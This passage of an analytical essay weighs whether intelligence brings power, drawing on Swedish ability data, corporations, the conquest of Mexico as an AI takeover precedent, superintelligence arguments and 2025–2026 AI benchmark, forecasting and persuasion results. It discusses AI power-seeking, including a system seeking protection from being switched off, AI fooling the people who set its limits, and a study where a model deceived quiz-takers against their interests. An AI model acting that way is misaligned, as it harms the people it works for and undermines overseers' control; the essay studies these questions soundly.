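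Sweden has better data on the people who gain political office, because for decades it tested nearly all young men for military service. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2017) matched these test scores to records of every municipal politician and national legislator. The average legislator scored more than half a standard deviation above the population average, and local politicians scored above it by a smaller margin. Politicians also outscored their brothers, so family background does not explain the whole difference. But with an advantage of that size, roughly a quarter of men would still score higher than the average legislator.

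The pattern in business is similar. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer (2018) used the Swedish scores of more than a million men and found that the median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability. More than 170,000 of the men scored at least that well, and almost none of them ran a large company. These chief executives scored about the same as doctors on cognitive ability but about half a standard deviation higher on a psychologist's assessment of traits such as persistence and emotional stability.

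Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol (2023) looked at the highest earners among 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

Keuschnigg and colleagues found that very high earners are not exceptionally able, but this doesn't show that extra intelligence stops helping beyond a certain point. Matt Brown, Jonathan Wai and Christopher Chabris (2021) looked for such a point in data on 48,558 people in Britain and the United States, and found no level of ability beyond which a higher score stopped being an advantage. Both results can be true if ability improves a person's chances at every level, while luck, connections and choice of career largely decide who becomes very rich.

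Grace also observes that many people who become famous through intelligence do so by displaying it. Writers, comedians and songwriters sometimes become very successful, while scientists and engineers, who use their intelligence to make choices about the world, less often become extremely rich or famous. She argues that if intelligence were so useful for strategy, using it should bring at least as much power as displaying it. She concedes that this may only reflect which careers give most of the rewards to a few people at the top.

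### Are people too alike for the effect to show?

These modest correlations might be misleading because people are so similar. Height is a poor guide to which professional basketball players earn the most because nearly all of them are tall, but it makes an enormous difference to which adults become professional players. Intelligence could likewise have a large effect on power that is hard to see within one species.

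Statisticians call this problem range restriction, and they have a standard correction for it. Suppose the correlation in a narrow group is *r*, and ability in a wider population is *u* times as varied, measured by its standard deviation. In the narrow group, ability accounts for *r*² of the variation in outcomes and everything else accounts for 1 − *r*². If each extra unit of ability has the same effect in the wider population, ability now contributes *r*²*u*² while everything else contributes the same as before. The correlation in the wider population is then:

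*corrected correlation = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)*

With *r* = 0.3 and *u* = 3, this gives 0.9 / √1.72, or about 0.69. Ability would then account for nearly half the variation in outcomes instead of 9 per cent. The table gives the result for other values.

| Correlation in the narrow group | Three times as varied | Ten times as varied |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

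Weak correlations between intelligence and power among people are compatible with a large effect across a wider range of minds. If the relation remains a straight line, with the same slope and the same amount of luck, far beyond the people researchers have measured, then any positive correlation, however weak, approaches 1 as the range of ability grows. But the two sides dispute whether power keeps rising with intelligence beyond the human range. Correcting the correlation for a wider range assumes that it does, so the correction can't settle the dispute.

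Grace rejects the premise that people are nearly identical in capability, using chess as her example. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their results, and a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst players at about 2,000 points, so the weaker player would score one point in roughly 100,000 games. Estimates of the gap between an amateur and someone moving pieces at random range from 400 to 2,800 points, but these are guesses from an online forum. Computers took about four decades to cross the human range, from amateur level in the 1950s to world champion level in 1997.

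Much of this spread comes from practice. In 2016 Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only about 0.24 between reasoning ability and chess skill. Chess ratings therefore do not show how much people differ in the underlying ability to think and learn. Chess may also be an unusual task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a talk, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives chess as an example of a task where computation limits human performance. In medical research the limit is missing knowledge, and he thinks most tasks are not like chess.

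### Intelligence against a head start

Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for trustworthiness all help people gain power, and someone can have any of them without being unusually intelligent. Grace knows of no reason to assume that a difference in intelligence will eventually outweigh differences in these resources. She imagines two people, Charlotte and David. The claim that Charlotte's share of control will grow if she starts with more control than David is different from the claim that it will grow if she is more intelligent but he starts with more of everything else.

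Whether Charlotte catches up with David depends on how much faster her resources grow than his. If David starts with 100 times her resources and his grow by 5 per cent a year while hers grow by 7 per cent, she needs about 244 years to overtake him. If hers grow by 20 per cent a year, she needs about 34. Even someone with a real advantage in intelligence may therefore die before catching up, and their heirs may not share their talent. An agent that did not age, or that could pass on its abilities unchanged, would not have this problem. It would still need to keep what it had gained, and David might use part of his much larger fortune to prevent that.

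### Corporations and states

Groups of people can do things that no individual could, but a group of more intelligent people is not always a more intelligent group. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and this depended more on how sensitive members were to one another and how evenly they shared the conversation than on their individual test scores. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found instead that individual intelligence explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) analysed 1,356 groups and again found that how members worked together mattered more than their individual intelligence.

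A corporation is far larger than these groups and can design an airliner or supply food to a continent. Grace uses corporations to test the argument that more capable agents will take control from people. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what most people want, since a company might seek profit in ways that harm society. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right goals, and corporations are far more capable than any one person. Grace says that if the argument were sound as it stands, corporations should already have taken control of the future from people. They cause serious problems, but people and other organised groups have so far kept those problems more or less under control.

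The East India Company, a British trading company, is nearly an exception. It took control of Bengal in the mid-eighteenth century, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 soldiers and ruled much of India. Parliament began to regulate it in 1773, and the British Crown took over its territories in 1858 after a large rebellion. Parliament could control the Company because its directors lived in London and Parliament could change its charter. People in Bengal had no such power, and the Company went on collecting land tax from them during the famine of 1770.

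Carlsmith replies that corporations outperform individuals mainly at work that people can divide among themselves. Human abilities still limit what a corporation can do, and human values still guide it in important ways, but neither has to be true of a corporation with no humans in it. The East India Company supports his reply, because its officers were people whom the British government could recall, prosecute or win over. Grace anticipates this kind of answer and points out that if corporations are safe because they consist of people, then greater capability is not enough to put an agent beyond control, and the argument has to explain what else is needed. Carlsmith accepts that the difference between individuals and groups is one of the main reasons the general warning about intelligent agents might be misleading.

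### The conquest of Mexico

The Spaniards had much more power than the Mexica when they conquered Mexico, but there is no good reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 16 horses and a few cannon. By August 1521 he had captured Tenochtitlan, the Mexica-ruled capital of the Aztec Empire, which had perhaps 200,000 people.

Steel weapons, armour, guns and horses let small numbers of Spaniards survive battles against much larger forces, but weren't enough to hold Tenochtitlan, the Mexica capital. In June 1520 the Mexica drove the Spaniards out and killed hundreds of them. The survivors escaped to Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that had long been at war with the Mexica. When Cortés returned to besiege the city the next year, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, who did most of the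 fighting.

By then smallpox had reached central Mexico. It killed a large share of the population, including the Mexica ruler Cuitláhuac, who had reigned for only about 80 days. It harmed both sides, killing many Tlaxcalans too, but most Spaniards were immune because they had caught it as children. Spaniards took the same weapons and diseases to the Maya region further south, but there was no single empire to capture there, and the last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

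Planning still mattered. Cortés learned about the empire's internal quarrels through Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke both Nahuatl and Maya, and he used those quarrels to recruit allies. He also knew how Spaniards had conquered islands in the Caribbean, while the Mexica had never dealt with Europeans. But the Tlaxcalans had their own plans and used Cortés against an old enemy, just as he used them. His advantage lay in what he knew and whom he could recruit, so we need not suppose he had a better brain.

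In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, used the conquest as a precedent for a takeover by AI. He argued that a small force had conquered a large region with technology and strategic cunning that were better than its rivals', but not vastly better. The conquest shows that a newcomer can gain power quickly without starting with much of it. But the outcome depended heavily on conditions the newcomer did not create, since Cortés might well have failed if the Tlaxcalans had refused to help him. The conquest is also a reason not to treat power as a measure of intelligence, because the fall of Tenochtitlan was not due to the Spaniards having superior minds.

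### Capability and power

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor think the debate about superintelligence focuses on the wrong property. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that intelligence is poorly defined across species and cannot be measured on a single scale. They say the property that matters is power, by which they mean "the ability to modify one's environment." This is closer to a capacity for transformation and control than to power in Carlsmith's sense, though technology often provides both. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales counts developing and controlling widely useful technologies as power in a sense like Carlsmith's.

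Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the growth of human power since the Stone Age to knowledge and technology, not biology, and conclude that an AI system should be compared with people who have the best tools, including other AI systems. They also distinguish a system's capability, what it is able to do, from its power, which depends partly on what people allow it to do. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, and should be. A system could not remove those limits just by improving its own design.

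Technology explains the growth of human power over time, but humans needed unusual brains to build and accumulate that technology. Technology and intelligence are therefore not always rival explanations of human power.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* responds to the objection that intelligence has many dimensions and no exact definition. It cites a 2017 joke paper in which Ben Garfinkel and colleagues used the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size also has many dimensions, and it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew. The AI Futures Project thinks that future systems could surpass people by so much that arguments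 about the exact definition would no longer matter.

That is a convincing answer to the claim that intelligence cannot be compared, but it does not show that intelligence brings power. Mozart was one of the most gifted composers in history, and he died in debt. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that general intelligence is not a single linear quantity, so a machine's excellent results on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify assuming that it has broad ability elsewhere. A system might be far ahead of people overall and still lack an ability it would need to gain power.

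The AI Futures Project replies more directly to the idea of outside limits. It expects very capable systems to help overcome them, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. It agrees that outside controls are valuable while AI systems are close to human level, but doubts that they would hold against much more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that their critics treat human ability as a biological quantity. In their view, people's abilities depend on how well they use their tools, so better AI will often make people more capable too. They apply this to forecasting and persuasion, where evidence about actual performance can help test their claim.

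The disagreement is partly about whether the people who set limits on a more intelligent system would be vulnerable to it. A prisoner's intelligence does not weaken a locked door, but it may make a guard easier to fool. Laws, budgets and permissions depend on people who can be mistaken or divided, as the Aztec Empire's subjects were in 1519. Better tools would help those people only if the tools were reliable and did not serve the system they were supposed to restrain.

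### Would an intelligent agent want power?

An agent that could gain power might have no interest in doing so. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate because both helped human ancestors reproduce. Intelligence, like horns, is a means of reaching goals and does not supply them. Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured those instincts, but AI systems have no such history, and engineers can give them other goals.

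Zador and LeCun support this with comparisons between animals. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males fight over access to females. Orangutans are mostly solitary, and again the males sometimes fight. They conclude that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and say that people who seek power are rarely the smartest. The Swedish data partly support the last claim, since legislators and chief executives are well above average in intelligence but seldom exceptional.

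Carlsmith hypothesizes that an agent with almost any objective may seek power because power would help it reach that objective, so his worry does not depend on an instinct to dominate. A system whose only objective was to cure a disease could use more money, more computers and protection from being switched off. It could work out that power was useful without having evolved a desire for it. The elephants provide little evidence about this possibility, since no one has shown that they make long-term plans of that kind.

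Grace doubts that the reasoning would lead an agent to seek very much power. She would like some good romance in her life, and controlling the universe might help in principle, but trying to take it over would be an absurdly difficult way to find a partner. For almost any human goal, seeking that much power takes far more effort than it is worth. An AI system might find it easier, but she asks whether it would be easy enough to make an obviously bad plan the best one. The answer depends on how ambitious the system's goals are and how strongly others would resist, as well as on its intelligence.

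## Can minds exceed human cognitive limits?

An agent that wanted power would still need the ability to get it. In the third step of his argument, Carlsmith claims that human cognition is nowhere near a hard limit, which would leave room for agents much more capable than people. A mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest is usually called a superintelligence. Nobody has built one, but engineers can compare brains with computers, and AI systems now do well enough at some difficult tasks to show whether the best humans are close to the best possible performance.

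### The brain and the computer

A human brain contains about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith notes that a neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second and send signals at no more than a few hundred metres a second. The skull must be small enough at birth to pass through the mother's pelvis. People also tire after some hours of work and can hold only about four unrelated items in mind at once.

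Most of these restrictions don't apply to computers. The table's figures for the speed of computers and their signals come from Carlsmith, who takes them from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Operating rate | Some hundreds of firings a second at most | About 2 billion clock cycles a second |
| Signal speed | Up to some hundreds of metres a second | Up to 300 million metres a second, using light |
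| Size | Must fit in a skull | Can fill a warehouse |
| Power | About 20 watts | Hundreds of watts for one AI chip, many megawatts for a data centre |
| Memory | Nobody can add more | Engineers can add more |
| Copying | Years of teaching, with losses | Exact copies of a program |

The speed of signals limits how large a mind can be without becoming slow. A signal moving at 100 metres a second takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. Light travels about 450 kilometres in that time, so the parts of a computer could be in different cities and still exchange signals as quickly as opposite ends of a brain.

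Brains are better in other ways, such as energy use. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, an early language model (a program that learns from text to predict and produce more of it), took 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly 400 times as much. But OpenAI had to train GPT-3 only once and could then run many copies, while every child has to learn from the beginning.

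People also need less experience than machines do to learn some skills. AI Futures Project observes that a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, while companies spent more than two decades developing self-driving cars. It sees no reason why machines should always need more practice than people, or why human learning should be the most efficient possible. This reply is reasonable, but it describes only what machines might do.

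### Why a faster clock does not mean equally fast thought

A computer's clock runs about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, but a processor core does only a few operations in each clock cycle, while a vast number of synapses are active at once. The difference in speed therefore does not imply that a computer could think ten million times faster.

Suppose that each synapse passes one signal a second, and that imitating the signal takes one operation. The brain would do the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second. A single processor core doing 2 billion operations a second, one after another, would need between 14 hours and 6 days to imitate one second of brain activity. Despite its fast clock, the core would therefore be at least 50,000 times slower than the brain.

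AI chips make up the difference by doing thousands of calculations at once. A leading chip from 2022 can do about 10^15 simple operations a second, which on these assumptions is about the speed of one brain. The assumptions could easily be wrong, since nobody knows how much calculation thinking requires. In a separate 2020 report, Carlsmith put the likely requirement at between 10^13 and 10^17 operations a second, so the same chip might match anywhere from a hundredth of a brain to a hundred brains.

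Processors also spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose a language model has a trillion stored numbers, each filling one byte, and chips must read all of them to produce each token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Sixteen chips that each read 3 trillion bytes a second could then produce at most 48 tokens, or about 36 words, a second for one user. That is roughly 14 times as fast as ordinary speech. Engineers can speed this up, for example by designing models that use only some of their numbers for each token, but the speed depends far more on how quickly the chips can read memory than on their clock speeds.

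The speed-ups people report in practice are large, but far below ten million times. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster writes that an AI system can do in half an hour research and analysis that would take the forecaster a week. If that means a 40-hour week, the system is 80 times faster. This figure is an estimate, not a measurement, and the forecaster has an interest in the claim because they work with a company that makes such systems.

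### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which could do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He imagines a mind running 10,000 times faster than a person's, able to read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A dropped cup that took half a second to hit the floor would seem to such a mind to fall for more than 80 minutes.

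A collective superintelligence would consist of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or organisation. Each member might be no more intelligent than a person. The collective would be best at problems its members could divide among themselves, as people in companies and scientific communities do.

Adding members does not always improve a group, however. In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus compared AI forecasters with a team of professional human forecasters, scoring both on the accuracy of their probabilities. The top AI forecaster alone was 4.51 points behind the humans on average. Combining the forecasts of two to ten of the best AI systems reduced the gap to about 2 points. Larger combinations did worse, because they included weaker forecasters.

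A quality superintelligence would be at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom explains the idea by comparing humans with other animals. A chimpanzee would not invent particle physics even if it could think for a thousand years, because it lacks abilities that physics requires. A quality superintelligence might likewise have abilities that humans lack.

Bostrom thinks any of these forms could eventually develop the technology to create the others. A very fast but otherwise human mind, for example, could spend thousands of subjective years designing a better one. If so, quality superintelligence might still be possible later even if it can't come first. Even a mind of ordinary quality could change a great deal if it were fast enough or there were enough copies of it.

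### Does intelligence involve unavoidable trade-offs?

Russell's comparison of humans with chimpanzees was a reply to Kevin Kelly, who doubts that any mind could be superhuman in general. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) argues that people wrongly picture intelligence as a ladder, with insects near the bottom and geniuses near the top. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is worse than a human at most other things. Kelly expects people to build many kinds of machine mind, each better than humans in some ways but none better at everything.

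Carlsmith's comparison of a mansion with a shack answers the objection that intelligence has no single scale. The definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest, which can be judged without combining them into a single score.

Kelly's more serious objection is that design always involves trade-offs, so a tool that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialised tool. This is true when both have the same resources, but a computer can have more resources than a brain. A general-purpose machine the size of a warehouse could be worse at chess than an equally large machine built only for chess, and still beat every human at chess and at everything else.

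Kelly also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum level of intelligence, given that no physical quantity is infinite. But a limit on intelligence need not be close to the human level. The fastest human sprinters reach about 25 miles per hour, and AI Futures Project points out that nobody would infer from this that light must travel at the same speed.

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), James Miles argues for a limit at the human level on the grounds that natural selection stopped favouring greater intelligence once language and culture let people cooperate in very large groups. He thinks the same would happen on any planet, so he expects intelligent aliens to have an average IQ of about 100. Even if he is right about evolution, this would not limit what matter can do, because engineers do not need natural selection to favour their designs. His theory would suggest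 that evolution stopped well short of the best possible mind, for reasons that have nothing to do with physics.

AI Futures Project makes a related argument about particular skills. Human ancestors did not survive by doing well in forecasting contests, so it would be a coincidence if evolution had made people as good at forecasting as anything can be.

### Could humans understand anything that can be understood?

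The physicist David Deutsch denies that there could be minds as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees. His argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) starts from the computer science result that any general-purpose computer can run any program that another computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch argues that people's ability to create explanations is similarly universal, with no limit beyond which things become incomprehensible. A mind could be faster than a human one or have more memory, but people could make up the difference with computers, just as they have long used pencil and paper.

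If Deutsch is right, the quality superintelligence Bostrom describes is impossible. Vinding makes a similar claim, that humans crossed a threshold which can be crossed only once, but Deutsch gives a reason for his. The weakest part of Deutsch's case is the step from computers to explanation. Computer scientists have proved that computers are universal, but nobody has proved that human understanding is, and people may be unable to notice explanations they cannot form.

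Speed and memory also matter more than Deutsch's conclusion suggests. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to settle a problem about colouring whole numbers, with a proof that took up about 200 terabytes. People understand how the computer searched, and other programs can check the result, but no one could read the proof in a lifetime. Kelly makes the same point in a different argument when he says that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory.

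Understanding an idea is easier than finding it. A student can learn calculus in a year, though the best mathematicians took generations to develop it. A mind that found ideas a thousand times faster than people do might explain each one clearly, and people would still be unable to keep up. Deutsch's argument therefore gives people reason to hope that they could understand such a mind's reasoning, but little assurance that they could compete with it.

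Some disagreement about superintelligence is only about the word, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider too poorly defined to be useful. People who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on which of two forecasters was more accurate. Results on specific tasks therefore avoid much of the dispute, and AI developers have recently produced many of them.

### Mathematics and long tasks

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems published by Epoch AI, which studies progress in AI. When Epoch released it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath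 problems across all difficulty levels, and the newer score is for a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems instead of the original 50. But the increase is so large that the corrections cannot plausibly account for most of it.

These problems have definite answers that somebody already knew. In October OpenAI published work on problems that nobody had solved. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189* (2026), reports solutions to 90 of the 500 leading open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) says that many of the papers include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the other papers could contain errors.

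Mowshowitz made a much larger claim in November, writing in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that has been open since 1859. A newsletter is weak evidence for a result of that importance. Even with a proof in Lean, people must confirm that the statement the computer checked is really the hypothesis. According to Mowshowitz, the proof originally had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Someone reading a line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need 24 years for the original and less than six weeks for the short version. If the claim holds up, it would support Deutsch's view that people can come to understand what a machine has found.

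METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests whether AI systems can do the same tasks. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected recent values downwards by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 it put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that it could not reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks.

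The horizon is much shorter if the system has to be reliable. In December 2025 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of only 27 minutes. METR finds these values by fitting a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)*

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *k* is how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two horizons give a *k* of about 0.59. If the same curve held for easier tasks, the system would succeed 95 per cent of the time only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. A system that can sometimes finish half a day's work may therefore still need someone to check it on much shorter tasks.

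Both horizons have been growing quickly. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80 per cent horizon doubles about every four months. Kelly wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of AI performance growing exponentially. METR's measure has since provided some evidence, but it counts hours of human work and does not show that intelligence itself is doubling.

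### What the best systems still get wrong

AI systems have been less successful on other tests. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 gives them unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the aim by trial and error. People can solve all the games. The best AI score was about 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

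ARC Prize uses its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, when it compares different companies' models. With a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's working information, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same day. The lower score from the standard harness is fairer for comparing models, and it shows that the system still struggled with something people can do. But the higher score shows that better supporting software could remove nearly all of this weakness. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI has since released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

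Open-ended research has been harder for AI systems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome.

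Two projects are too few to establish a general limit, and companies have released better models since July, but the contrast with mathematics is still informative. A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can often check it, while researchers writing a paper also have to choose a worthwhile question and persuade experts that their experiments answer it. Current systems may do best where success is easy to verify, which would make mathematics a poor guide to their ability elsewhere.

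### What did Narayanan and Kapoor predict?

In April 2025, before most of these results, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI could greatly outperform people in few real-world tasks, because chance decides so much of the outcome and people are already close to the best achievable performance. AI Futures Project quotes their two examples in full.

They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams and especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. These predictions are consistent with AI beating the average person, changing some people's minds, or matching trained humans.

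### Have AI systems overtaken human forecasters?

Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.09, while someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. According to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*, the best human forecasters scored 0.081 on the ForecastBench test in October 2025, and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101.

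By July 2026 that gap had apparently closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. It ranked above the typical superforecaster on questions taken from prediction platforms, which include one-off events. On questions about regular data series, AI systems had already matched superforecasters in May.

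The institute warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has estimated how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss their reasoning in teams. It also says that an earlier language model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown, so systems might score well by copying other people's judgements. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but these are good reasons not to treat the ForecastBench score as a win over a team.

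From January to April 2026, Metaculus ran a more direct comparison in which ten professional forecasters and a team of AI systems answered the same 99 questions. The AI systems could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus used each team's median forecast for yes-or-no questions and similar methods for the rest. The AI team scored an average of 1.25 points per question below the professionals, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.87 points below to 2.37 above. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had been 20.03 points behind.

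That result is close to a tie, but it does not prove the teams were equal. The professionals had the better score on 64 per cent of questions, while the AI team tended to win by larger margins. Humans did better in individual comparisons, with nine of the ten professionals scoring higher than every individual AI system. The AI team was ahead on numerical questions, though there were only 21 of them, and behind on the others. Good Judgment's claim that professionals have beaten AI systems by a large margin in all of Metaculus's quarterly competitions is no longer true.

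In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by the middle of 2027. In September, an AI system became the first to win the Metaculus Cup, an open competition held several times a year. Other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winning system. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

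The cup shows that an AI system can beat every person who enters a serious open competition. It does not quite test what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, because the entrants compete individually, they are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered matters such as the price of oil and the spread of a virus as well as politics. In a field of hundreds, the winner probably also had some luck, though luck is a less convincing explanation when AI systems take three of the top five places. Telling the Future compares such successes to exhibition matches.

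Nobody has shown that AI leads on every kind of forecast. The cup's questions all resolved within about four months, and AI forecasters have not existed long enough for a rigorous test over several years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) says that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, but that experts thought it still trailed superforecasters on conditional ones, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Decision-makers need answers to conditional questions to compare policies.

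The prediction about forecasting has held so far in its exact form, because the best evidence on teams shows a near tie. It looks much less secure in the future, given how much the AI team improved in a year. But the result might stay near a tie if human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) expects the next year or two to settle whether they are.

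### Can AI persuade people against their interests?

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with debate champions and professional fundraising canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debate champions and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Both human groups were trained persuaders, so the study avoids the usual weakness of comparing AI with whoever signs up.

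A donation costs the donor money, but it isn't necessarily against the donor's self-interest, since many people want to give to good causes and are glad to be asked. Changing someone's opinion in a debate matches the prediction even less closely, because that person may lose nothing by it.

An earlier experiment tested self-interest more directly. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers in an online quiz, and had either a human or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet try to persuade them to choose particular answers. The human persuaders received bonuses for succeeding. The model was more persuasive than the humans whether it argued for right or wrong answers, and people who followed its wrong advice earned less. But the human persuaders were ordinary participants without special training. The quiz-takers also thought they were choosing the answer that would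 pay, so the model had deceived them about their interests, not persuaded them to disregard them.

Together, these experiments make the prediction about persuasion look doubtful. One compared AI with trained humans, and the other measured harm to the person persuaded. An experiment that did both would be a fairer test. *ai is not normal technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, treats both their predictions as already false or soon to be. That claim is too strong for forecasting, where AI has not clearly beaten a trained team, but more defensible for persuasion.

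*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of the most important essays on their newsletter, includes an August 2026 essay on AI agents' failure at open-ended research and a June 2026 essay arguing that AI will not replace software engineers. No title on the list is about these forecasting or persuasion results.

### Experts with tools, and institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI makes people more capable, and that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. One version of the second claim is true however capable AI becomes, because a person can always copy the AI's answer and do just as well. But someone who only copies the answer contributes nothing, so it would be odd to credit them with the result.

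Whether people add anything to what a computer can do alone depends on the task. In 2005 two amateur chess players using three computers won a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust. Chess programs have improved so much since then that a human partner now adds little. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems, and people working with AI systems. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. They tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

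Forecasting may still be at the stage where humans and AI both contribute. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he uses his company's AI as he would another professional forecaster. The Metaculus comparison tests the AI team against professionals, but it does not show how those professionals would do if each could also consult the best AI forecasts.

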